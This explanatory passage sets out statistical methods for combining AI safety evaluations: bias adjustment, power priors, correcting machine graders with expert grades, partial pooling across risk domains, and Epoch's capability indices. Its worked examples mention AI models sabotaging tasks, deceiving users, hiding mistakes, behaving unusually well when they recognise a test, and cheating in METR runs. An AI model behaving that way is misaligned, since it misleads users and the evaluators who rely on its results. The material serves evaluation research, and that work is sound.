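*quality weight = between-source variance ÷ (between-source variance + bias variance)*

Spiegelhalter and Best gave randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. With the running example's between-source spread of 4 points, a weight of 0.5 implies a bias with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a weight of 0.2 implies one of 8 points. Critics can then debate the size of the bias in points, which is more useful than debating how many stars a study deserves.

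### A meta-analysis of AI persuasion

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, tried both a broad and a restricted set of studies to find out whether language models persuade people better than humans do. They searched for papers published up to 22 May 2025, including preprints, and read 49 in full. They excluded 38 for methodological reasons and four for missing statistics, which left seven studies with 12 separate effects and 17,422 participants.

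They converted each effect to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the models were more persuasive. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. *I*² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce.

| Studies included | Effects | Participants | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval | *I*² |
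|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 17,422 | 0.023 | −0.048 to 0.099 | 76% |
| Peer-reviewed only | 9 | 8,303 | 0.046 | −0.052 to 0.145 | 74% |

(Elsewhere in the paper the upper limit for all studies is 0.093, which fits the average slightly better.)

Both sets give an average close to zero, and Hölbling and colleagues conclude that including preprints did not bias their result. The agreement shows that the main finding doesn't depend on peer-review status. But nine of the 12 effects are in both sets, so the two averages could hardly have differed much, and any bias in those nine effects is in both averages.

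The restriction also changed which models the estimate covers. The three effects it removed came from 9,119 participants, more than half of the total, and were the only ones that tested Claude models. The remaining effects cover only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The restricted set therefore differs from the full set in the age and developer of the models as well as in peer review, and the effects of these differences could have cancelled out. Neither set provides much evidence about current models, since the newest model in the full set is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

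The label "all studies" is also too broad for the larger set, because the inclusion criteria had already removed most of the papers the team read. Comparing these seven studies with the 38 rejected for their methods would have better tested whether strict standards matter.

Models may be more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others, even though the average difference is near zero. The published figures imply a between-source spread of about 0.1, so the true effect in a given setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. Someone worried about political chatbots can't get the effect in that setting from the average.

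The two tests for missing studies gave different results. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, indicated possible bias (*p* = 0.018). The trim-and-fill method, which checks for gaps where unpublished studies should be, found none. One small study of personalised messages had an unusually large positive effect. Hölbling and colleagues consider the risk of publication bias low and attribute the Egger's test result to the small number of studies and the large differences between them. Their explanation is plausible, but neither test is very informative with only 12 effects.

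They also tried to explain the variation by regression, as Greenland and O'Rourke would recommend. Model type, conversation format and topic each explained no significant variation when tested alone, but together they appeared to explain 82% of the variation between studies. However, the combined regression estimates six numbers from 12 effects, and its estimates imply that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other features are held constant. The researchers warn that they may have overfitted the data, so that the regression reflects chance differences. That seems likely with only 12 effects, and few AI risk domains have even that many comparable results.

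### Adjusting each result for bias

When there are too few studies for a regression, reviewers can ask experts to estimate each study's bias. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, set out a procedure for this:

1. Define the target question precisely.
2. For each study, write a short protocol for an ideal version of it, with the same aims but no flaws in execution.
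3. Compare the real study with its ideal version to find internal biases, such as graders who knew which group they were judging.
4. Compare the ideal version with the target question to find external biases, such as a different dose or population.
5. Ask several assessors to mark a range for each bias, wide enough that the true value is twice as likely to lie inside it as outside.
6. Convert the ranges into an average bias and a variance, then correct the study's result.

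In its simplest form, the correction is:

*adjusted result = result − expected bias*

*adjusted variance = sampling variance + bias variance*

The reviewer then combines the adjusted results in the usual way, giving more weight to those with less variance and allowing for any remaining spread between studies.

Suppose a model without tools completes a laboratory task in 10 of 100 trials. Assessors think the lack of tools lowered the success rate by 5 to 25 points. The expected bias is −15 points with a standard deviation of about 10, so the adjusted result is 25%. Its variance rises from 9 to 109, which cuts the study's weight to about a twelfth of what it was, before accounting for variation between sources. Unlike a quality score, this procedure shifts the result in the direction the assessors expect as well as reducing its influence.

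Turner and colleagues use a different method for biases that depend on the size of the effect. Testing a model without tools probably causes a bias of this kind, because a model that would have scored 5% with tools can't lose 15 points without them. For such a bias, assessors would estimate the proportion by which it reduced the score.

Their example concerns an injection that prevents a dangerous immune reaction in some pregnancies. A review for the UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) had found 11 relevant studies, only one of them a randomised trial. NICE relied mainly on the two that best matched British practice. Turner and colleagues reanalysed eight, leaving out one with inadequate data on its comparison group and two that reused another study's comparison group. An odds ratio below 1 means the injection reduced the risk.

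| Studies included | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two most relevant, unadjusted | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| All eight, unadjusted | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| All eight, adjusted for bias | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 |

All three analyses favour the injection. The adjusted analysis uses eight studies, but its interval is wider than the one from only two, because the two-study analysis treated its studies as free of bias. The adjustment reduced the precision of those two studies the most, so choosing the most relevant studies had not avoided bias.

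One objection is that the corrections are opinions. The four assessors were Turner and colleagues themselves, and they admit that a real review should involve people from more disciplines. They reply that reviewers make even stronger judgments, without stating them, when they exclude a study and treat the rest as perfect. In this case the assessors' differences of opinion had little effect, since their four separate estimates ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31. A later analysis, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, had four people with quantitative expertise judge internal biases and four people who knew the treatment judge external ones. For an AI evaluation, those groups could be statisticians and domain experts.

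A more serious problem for AI evaluations is that the method treats biases in different studies as unrelated. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these biases are probably correlated, and that the studies should therefore get even less weight. In the running example, an aggregator who allowed for a 5-point bias in each of the eighteen weak studies separately, then combined them with two good ones, would report a typical error of 2.0 points when the real figure is 4.2. If all eighteen teams used the same default settings, the assessors need to estimate the resulting bias once, for the whole group.

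The procedure is also slow. Each assessor needed at least two hours per study, and one person spent another three hours per study completing the checklist. With four assessors, twenty studies would therefore take at least 220 person-hours.

An aggregator who doesn't want to estimate an average bias can set limits on the bias instead. Villner and Bottai describe a method by the economist Charles Manski, who widens each study's result by the largest plausible bias and keeps only the values that fit every study. Suppose the careful laboratory tests, which average 35%, could be wrong by up to 15 points either way, and the weak tests, which average 10%, are between 5 and 30 points too low. The careful tests then allow 20% to 50% and the weak ones 15% to 40%, so only values from 20% to 40% fit both. If the ranges didn't overlap, either a study would have a worse flaw than assumed or the limits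 would be wrong.

### Power priors

A power prior lets analysts count weaker data as if there were less of it. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) designed it for medical researchers with data from an earlier, similar study. An aggregator could treat results from weak AI tests the same way.

It builds on Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a prior distribution (a description of which values are plausible before seeing the data) and updates it using the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible value. A power prior raises the likelihood of the weaker data to a power between 0 and 1, written *a*₀:

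*updated distribution ∝ likelihood of good data × (likelihood of weaker data)^a₀ × initial prior*

Setting *a*₀ to 0 ignores the weaker data, and setting it to 1 counts them in full. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that if the earlier study had *n*₀ patients, using an intermediate value is like adding *a*₀ × *n*₀ of them to the new study.

For failure rates, the calculation needs only counts, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a careful test finds 5 failures in 50 trials, and weaker tests find 40 in 1,000. The analyst multiplies the weaker tests' failures and successes by *a*₀ and adds them to the careful test's counts. With an initial prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the results are:

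| *a*₀ | Trials borrowed | Estimated failure rate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.5% | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 7.8% | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 0.6 |

(The first estimate is above 10% because the initial prior pulls it slightly towards 50%.)

As *a*₀ rises, the estimate moves towards the weaker tests' 4% and looks more precise. A power prior discounts the weaker data but doesn't correct them, so if those tests understate failures, a larger *a*₀ also biases the estimate further downwards.

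The right value also depends on how much weak data there is. In the running example, the average of the eighteen weak studies has an expected squared error of about 29, mostly from the shared bias. About 31 independent, unbiased trials would give the same expected error. The weak studies contain 1,800 trials, so *a*₀ should be about 31/1,800, or 0.017. With 180 such studies and 18,000 trials, it should fall to about 0.002, because the extra trials don't reduce the shared bias. Setting *a*₀ to 0.2 would give the weak studies far too much influence in either case.

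Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several settings, including some that give the earlier data little weight and some that give it a lot. In one example, they analysed an AIDS treatment trial of 183 patients using an earlier trial of 823. Instead of fixing *a*₀, they gave it a prior distribution and let the data update it. When that distribution had an average of 0.98, the 95% interval for the treatment's effect included zero. When they raised the average to 0.99 and made the distribution slightly narrower, the interval excluded zero, so an analyst who reported only this second setting would have claimed a clear benefit.

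Analysts can estimate *a*₀ from the data, with the aim of giving the earlier results more weight when they agree with the new ones. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that the standard way of doing this never counts the earlier data in full, even for two nearly identical results of 0.15 and 0.16 with the same standard error. According to *ANPP* (2024), the weight estimated this way shrinks to zero in large data sets if there is any real difference between the two sources, however small. *From priors to performance* (2026) compares power priors with alternatives, including one that mixes a prior based on the earlier data with a vague one and shifts weight between them as new results arrive.

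*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) describes how much to borrow as a question that has been open since Ibrahim and Chen introduced the power prior. For AI evaluations with only one or two good results, the data provide little information about *a*₀, so choosing it requires a judgment about bias.

### Weighting by expected error

An aggregator who can quantify the likely bias can weight the good and weak groups directly. If the two groups' errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to each group's expected squared error. In the running example, this error is 34 ÷ *k* for the average of *k* good studies and about 29 for the average of the eighteen weak ones. With two good studies, the good group's error is 17, so it gets 63% of the weight and the weak group gets 37%.

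| Good studies | Typical error, good studies alone | Typical error, all studies equally | Typical error, weighted | Weight on weak group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 37% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 6% |

When there are only one or two good studies, giving weaker results less weight works better than either excluding them or counting them equally. With twenty good studies, the choice makes almost no difference. Weak studies are therefore most useful in rarely tested domains, where an aggregator also knows the least about their bias.

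Weighting can do worse than exclusion if the bias is larger than assumed. These weights assume a shared bias with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true bias is 15 points and there are two good studies, weighting gives a typical error of 6.2 points, compared with 4.1 from leaving the weak studies out. Weighting is still better than counting all twenty studies equally, which would give 13.6. With two good studies, weighting beats exclusion as long as the true bias is less than about 8.4 points in either direction.

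The aggregator also has to include the shared bias in the calculation. Ordinary meta-analysis weights are based only on sampling error and between-source spread, so they would give the weak group 81% of the weight. The typical error would then be 4.4 points, again worse than excluding that group.

Economists face a similar problem when they combine forecasts. A simple average is often more accurate than a weighted one, even though the best possible weights can't do worse than equal ones. Smith and Wallis, in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), attribute this to errors in estimating the weights. If the best weights are close to equal, weighting can improve accuracy only slightly, and estimation errors can easily reduce it by more.

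The same is true in the running example. Weighting the good and weak groups' averages equally gives a typical error of 4.0 points with one good study and 3.4 with two, almost as low as with the best weights. With two good studies, any weight on the weak group between 20% and 55% keeps the typical error at or below about 3.5 points, so it isn't worth working out whether the weight should be 35% or 39%.

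But the forecasting result does not justify averaging all twenty studies equally. When two of them are good, that gives the weak group 90% of the weight, well outside the safe range. Splitting the weight equally between the two groups also works badly when one is much more accurate. With twenty good studies, it more than doubles the typical error, to 2.8 points. Forecasters can compare old predictions with what happened, but AI evaluators rarely learn the true rate of harm, so they have even less reason to trust finely tuned weights.

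### Using expert grades to correct machine grades

All these methods depend on assumptions about bias. Sometimes an aggregator can measure the bias instead, by applying a quick method and a careful one to the same cases. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of careful measurements to correct a large number of quick ones.

Suppose an AI grader has marked 5,000 of a model's answers and judged 14% of them harmful. Experts then grade a separate random sample of 200 answers, and the machine grades the same 200. The experts judge 9% harmful and the machine 12%, so in this sample the machine is 3 points too high. The corrected rate is:

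*machine rate on the large set + (expert rate − machine rate on the sample) = 14 + (9 − 12) = 11%*

The precision of the correction depends on how often the machine and the experts disagree. Here they disagree on 4% of the sample, or eight answers. The machine wrongly flagged seven harmless answers and missed one harmful one. The variance of the corrected rate has two parts, again in squared percentage points:

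*(variance of the disagreements ÷ 200) + (variance of the machine grades ÷ 5,000) = 1.96 + 0.24 = 2.20*

The square root gives a standard error (the typical chance error of an estimate) of 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the experts' grades alone. Experts working without the machine would need to grade about 370 answers to be as precise. Using the machine's grades without correction would give a standard error of 0.5 points, but the estimated rate would probably be about 3 points too high.

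The corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the expert grades alone if the machine disagreed with the experts on more than about 8% of answers while the average rates stayed the same. A later refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic reduces this risk by weighting the machine grades according to how closely they track the experts' grades. In this example the best weight is about 0.68, which gives a rate of 10.4% and a standard error of 1.3 points.

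The 200 answers must be a random sample from the same population as the 5,000. If the experts chose the most worrying answers, or graded answers from an earlier version of the model, the correction might not apply to the rest. The method also treats the experts' grades as correct, so any mistakes the experts tend to make will remain in the corrected estimate.

It also cannot correct errors that occurred before grading. If the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well, the experts and the machine would both be grading unrepresentative answers. An aggregator can still use the same arithmetic to correct some of these errors if someone reruns the test in a better way. For example, if a large test gave the model no tools, a team could repeat a random sample of its tasks with tools and use the average difference to correct the full result. Repeating a few hundred tasks would measure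 the bias that the assessors in the earlier example had to guess.

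## Estimating a rarely tested domain from better-tested ones

When a domain has only one small study, an aggregator has almost nothing to reweight or correct. If evaluators have tested similar domains well, those results are useful evidence. Partial pooling uses them by moving the uncertain estimate towards the average for the similar domains.

Suppose a model sabotages its task in 5 of 25 trials, a rate of 20% with a standard error of 8 points. In related domains, such as deceiving users and hiding mistakes, its failure rates average 10%, with a spread of 5 points between domains. The aggregator could report 20% based only on the sabotage study, or 10% based only on the related domains.

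A hierarchical model gives an answer in between. One level describes how test results vary by chance around each domain's true rate, and the other describes how the true rates vary around their average. The relative size of the two variations sets how much the sabotage study counts:

*weight on own result = spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²) = 25 ÷ (25 + 64) = 0.28*

*pooled estimate = 10 + 0.28 × (20 − 10) = 12.8%*

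*standard deviation = √[(25 × 64) ÷ (25 + 64)] = 4.2 points*

Reaching that precision by testing alone would take about 89 trials instead of 25. Pooling can also change a decision. If a company must add safeguards when the rate exceeds 20%, the estimated chance of exceeding that threshold is about 50% from the sabotage study alone and under 5% after pooling.

### The Fay–Herriot method

The statisticians Robert Fay and Roger Herriot developed a general version of this calculation in 1979. They wanted to estimate income per head in American places with fewer than 1,000 people, as *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes, and surveys reach very few households in places that small. They also had housing data and tax records, according to *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025). Their model has two levels:

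*survey result = true value + sampling error*

*true value = value predicted from known features + the place's own deviation*

Each estimate therefore moves towards the value that a regression predicts for similar places, rather than towards one national average. On real data, the combined estimates beat both the raw survey results and the regression predictions, according to *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (2014). *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) notes that the US Census Bureau adopted the method and that a federal programme uses it to estimate poverty by county. Statisticians have also applied it successfully to yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026), and most AI failure data take that form.

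In an AI evaluation, domains take the place of towns. A useful feature might be the failure rate of the developer's previous model in each domain. If a regression on that feature predicted 18% for sabotage, with a remaining spread of 3 percentage points, the pooled estimate would be 18.2% instead of 12.8%. But fitting a regression requires well-tested domains, and an aggregator may have only five or six.

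The spread is also hard to estimate from so few domains. Fay and Herriot looked for the spread at which the observed variation matched what their model predicted. Suppose six related domains have measured rates of 6%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 12% and 14%, each with a standard error of 4 points. Chance alone would usually produce more variation than that, so the estimated spread is zero and the sabotage estimate drops to their average of 10%. Even if the true spread were 5 points, six domains with these standard errors would give an estimate of zero about one time in seven.

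The pooled result depends heavily on this number:

| Assumed spread (points) | Weight on own result | Pooled estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Average estimate if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 10.6% | 1.9 | 10.9% |
| 5 | 28% | 12.8% | 4.2 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 61% | 16.1% | 6.2 | 19.1% |
| 20 | 86% | 18.6% | 7.4 | 22.9% |

The method also treats each result's sampling variance as known. *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* points out that this makes the final error look too small. In the sabotage study, the 8-point standard error covers only chance variation. Adding the 4-point spread between teams from the running example would raise it to 8.9 points.

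In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present UK AISI software for analysing AI evaluations with hierarchical models. The software can pool results across models, domains and subdomains, and they recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domain scores.

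With thousands of questions, pooling hardly changes either domain's score, but with 20 the prior assumptions would matter a great deal. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but the prior in this example gives a 95% chance that the spread between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. If the spread were half that, a domain's own results on 20 questions would get only about 5% of the weight in its estimate. Anyone who reuses the example for a small evaluation should first try a wider prior.

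### When the untested domain is unusual

If the true sabotage rate were 25%, studies of 25 trials would find 25% on average, but pooling would lower the average estimate to about 14%. The usual 95% interval around the pooled estimate would contain the true rate only about 14% of the time. The pooled estimate would typically be off by 11 percentage points, compared with 8 for the study alone.

Pooling reduces the typical error only when the true rate is close enough to the average of the related domains:

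*largest helpful distance = √(standard error² + 2 × spread²) = √(64 + 50) = 10.7 points*

If sabotage belongs to the same family of risks, its true rate will fall within that distance about 97% of the time. But 25 trials are too few to confirm that it does. If the true rate were 25%, a standard test of whether the sabotage result fits with the others would detect a mismatch only about a third of the time.

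The mathematical case for pooling is that it can reduce the total error across domains. *Dominance properties of constrained Bayes and empirical Bayes estimators* (2013) explains that pooling improves on separate estimates in this sense when statisticians estimate at least three areas together. The estimate for one area can still become much less accurate. That may be acceptable to an agency that publishes income estimates for thousands of towns, but an evaluator may care most about the one domain where the model is unusually dangerous.

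A model may also behave worse than average in rarely tested domains, because developers can train it to behave well on the risks they measure and get less feedback about the others. Pooling would then make the model look about as safe in the least-tested domains as in the most-tested ones.

A simple precaution is to limit how far pooling can move an estimate. With a limit of 4 percentage points, the sabotage estimate would be 16% instead of 12.8%, and if the true rate were 25%, the average estimate would be about 21%. The limit makes the error larger when the true sabotage rate is typical of the group.

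### When domains are alike enough to pool

Pooling assumes that an informed person who hasn't seen the results would have no reason to expect a higher rate in one domain than in another. If a developer has installed a special filter for biology questions, that assumption fails for biology. The aggregator should either include the filter in the regression or leave biology out of the pool.

The rates must also describe the same kind of event, and the tests must use similar elicitation. Otherwise, a domain tested without tools may look safer than the rest.

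An aggregator can check the pool by leaving out each well-tested domain in turn and predicting its rate from the others. If the predictions miss by 15 points, a spread of 5 points between domains is too small. This check can show that the well-tested domains don't belong together, but it can't prove that the rarely tested domain belongs with them.

Correlations between domains are weaker evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. This suggests that a model's mathematics scores help predict its coding scores, but Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate highly because newer models do better at almost everything. Two benchmarks can also rank models identically while one has failure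 rates near 5% and the other near 50%. Epoch's benchmarks are mostly capability tests, whereas the safety benchmarks discussed earlier fell into nearly unrelated groups.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a working example of borrowing information across tests. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, even when two models have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation, which has the same form as the item response formula described earlier, with capability in place of ability and slope in place of discrimination:

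*expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))]*

Epoch illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. Once Epoch has estimated a model's capability from some benchmarks, it can use the equation to predict the model's scores on the rest.

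*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty on large values, called regularization, to help the calculation settle on an answer.

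Like partial pooling, regularization pulls estimates towards a chosen value. But the penalty pulls them towards zero on an arbitrary scale, not towards the average of related models, so its strength of 0.1 is a technical setting rather than a judgment about how similar the models are.

Epoch has since replaced this fit with a Bayesian one, announced on 4 November 2026, according to its staff page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads the work. The new version reports a 90% credible interval for each model. It pools information about slopes and noise across benchmarks, but its prior for capability is flat over a wide range, so a model with few scores gets a wider interval and is not pulled towards the average model.

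The index uses a broad set of evidence. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. It acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results, but says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they publish scores regardless of outcome. These sources can't remove the effect, and a model with few independent results remains more exposed to it.

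Epoch adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in a benchmark. In an early version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors. The highest possible score on those tiers was therefore 57%, so Epoch adjusts a raw score of 40% to about 70%. It then takes each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort. This suits a measure of capability, but the best of several noisy runs tends to be too high, especially for models that testers have run many times.

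To enter the general index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores near either end say little about capability.

### One ability or several

The equation assumes that one number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they found that the equation still predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. But the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test discussed earlier, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

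Epoch also publishes domain indices, each covering one field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit, then re-estimate each model's capability using only that field's tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, a mathematics index of 170 and a software index of 164. Epoch scales the domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show that models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

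Epoch needs only two benchmark scores to calculate a model's domain index. It estimates the index's uncertainty partly by resampling the model's scores in that domain with replacement, but two scores allow only three combinations: the first twice, the second twice, or one of each. If the two scores happen to agree, the interval can be far too narrow, as in a meta-analysis of two studies.

Partial pooling could help here. Suppose a model's general ECI is 155 and two mathematics benchmarks suggest 165, with a standard error of 6 points. If mathematics and general scores usually differ by about 3 points, the pooled mathematics estimate is 157. Here too, pooling could underestimate a model trained mainly for mathematics, whose true mathematics score might be 165.

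A Bayesian extension of the index estimates four abilities for each model: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each estimate has its own uncertainty interval, so a model can be well measured on one ability and poorly on another. The four-ability version also predicts held-out scores better than a single number.

This extra detail requires stronger assumptions, because the data fill only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of abilities until it included the assumptions that experts do at least as well as ordinary people and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on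 agentic tasks.

No current frontier model has been run on the older question-answering tests that best define the fourth ability. The calculation still produces an estimate and an interval for these models, but both come mainly from the assumption about model families. Anyone who uses such a figure should check how many of the model's test scores bear on that ability.

### Why the Cyber ECI adds its own benchmarks

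Only two of the 59 benchmarks in the general list, Cybench and ExploitBench, are plainly about hacking. That is too few for a useful cyber index, so Epoch adds 34 cyber benchmarks. The general fit has no difficulty or slope for these, so Epoch first uses the older method to refit all the benchmarks together. Results from models that have taken both general and cyber tests link the two groups to the same scale.

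This refit also covers some models that have too few general scores for the main index, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it relies on more variable evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes about fifteen benchmarks for the first edition. Epoch read UK AISI's results off published charts and copied OpenAI's from system cards. It also included an internal benchmark from the security company XBOW, although it could not confirm further details with the company.

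Epoch had to judge the highest possible score on some tests. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 known software flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack. Epoch set the maximum at 65% and found that any maximum of at least 50% gave similar results.

The first edition also counted the four difficulty tiers of UK AISI's hacking exercises as separate benchmarks. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting a benchmark into two similar parts doubles its weight. The tiers differ in difficulty, so the warning applies only partly, but one organisation's choices still count several times.

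On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch found no benchmark that could still separate the best models by how well they find flaws in source code, so the index can't show how much better Mythos Preview was at that.

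Evidence from real use did not settle the question either. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding them, so higher spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, which is heavily audited internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

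### From capability to risk

All these indices measure capability, which is only one input to a risk estimate. For cyberattacks, a simple estimate is:

*extra successful attacks = attempts × share that get past safeguards × rise in success rate*

Suppose people attempt 1,000 attacks a year with a model's help. Safeguards stop 90% of them, and for the rest the model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points. The model therefore adds three successful attacks a year. If a new model doubles the rise to 6 points but its safeguards stop 99% of attempts, it adds only 0.6 a year, even though it is more capable. If the developer publishes its weights and attackers remove the safeguards, it adds 60.

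Each part of this formula needs its own evidence. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the leading closed models on the Cyber ECI. This gap helps show when a capability may become available without the developer's safeguards. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The price affects how many people can afford to try.

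The aggregator must then multiply the number of attacks by the harm from each, which no benchmark measures. A single attack on a hospital may do more harm than hundreds on personal websites, so even a precise forecast of the number of attacks would leave much of the risk unknown.

### Detecting a threshold when hard tests are too expensive

Some domains have many easy tests but few hard ones, because hard tests cost more. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates what happens when evaluators on a limited budget drop the hardest tasks first.

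The simulation runs from 2025 to 2030 and uses METR's finding that the time horizon of AI systems doubles about every seven months. A full evaluation covers tasks that a model completes between 10% and 90% of the time. Bova found that when a task takes humans twice as long, testing a model on it costs roughly twice as much.

Under that rule, a few long tasks use most of the money. Suppose a full evaluation has tasks from 1 to 64 hours, with the same number in each doubling of length. Half the budget would cover tasks up to about 32 hours, but a tenth would cover only those up to about 7 hours.

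Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The first, which he uses to represent current practice, is a weighted score that adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. The second, which METR uses for time horizons, fits a logistic curve and finds its 50% point. The capability threshold is 2^20 seconds (about 12 days), which the paper misprints as "220 seconds".

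A small invented example shows why the two methods differ. A model exactly at the threshold has these success rates on five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty level | Success rate | Contribution to weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 |

The full score is 5.4, so the evaluators set their alarm there. If they can no longer run levels 4 and 5, the same model scores only 3.9 and would have to improve by about one and a half levels to set off the alarm. If each level is a doubling of task length, that would take nearly 11 months at the assumed rate of progress. With only the two easiest levels left, even a perfect model would score 3, so the alarm could never go off. The logistic estimator would still place the 50% point at level 3, because the success rates on the easier levels lie on the same curve.

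Bova's simulation had the same pattern. The logistic estimator detected the threshold at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score detected it late, and missed it entirely more often as the budget shrank.

However, the assumptions favour the logistic estimator. Bova generates the models' success rates from a logistic curve, so the estimator has the right shape by design. He also gives every simulated model the same slope, although he notes that the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. A real model might do well on short tasks but fail abruptly on longer ones, and nobody could tell this from the short tasks alone.

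Chance errors also grow when the curve extends beyond the tests. In the example with two levels left, if the model passed 16 of 20 tasks at level 2 instead of 15, the estimated 50% point would move from level 3 to level 3.7, making the time horizon about 60% longer. METR had the same difficulty in a real evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where its interval was extremely wide after it discarded the runs with cheating.

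Evaluators could partly fix the weighted score's fault by lowering the alarm threshold when they drop tasks, but Bova's version keeps the threshold fixed. His result is therefore a good argument against comparing the score from a reduced test with the old threshold, but a weaker argument for trusting a fitted curve far beyond the hardest task anyone has run.

### Choosing the next evaluation

An aggregator with money for one more study should compare how much it would reduce the error in each domain, and how costly an error there would be. If the current estimate has variance *v* and a new study has error variance *s*, the expected reduction is:

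*reduction in variance = v² ÷ (v + s)*

A good study in the running example has an error variance of 34, including variation between teams. The table applies this value to three hypothetical domains. The cost weight represents how harmful an error of a given size would be, and someone has to choose it openly.

| Domain | Current variance | Reduction from one study | Cost weight | Weighted benefit |
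|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, twenty good studies | 1.7 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Sabotage, one study plus pooling | 18 | 6.2 | 10 | 62 |
| Bad medical advice, pooling only | 25 | 10.6 | 2 | 21 |

A sabotage study has the highest priority, although a study of medical advice would reduce the variance more. Twenty cyber studies already exist, so another would add almost nothing, however serious cyberattacks are. If the sabotage study costs more than about three times as much as the medical one, the medical study gives more benefit per dollar.

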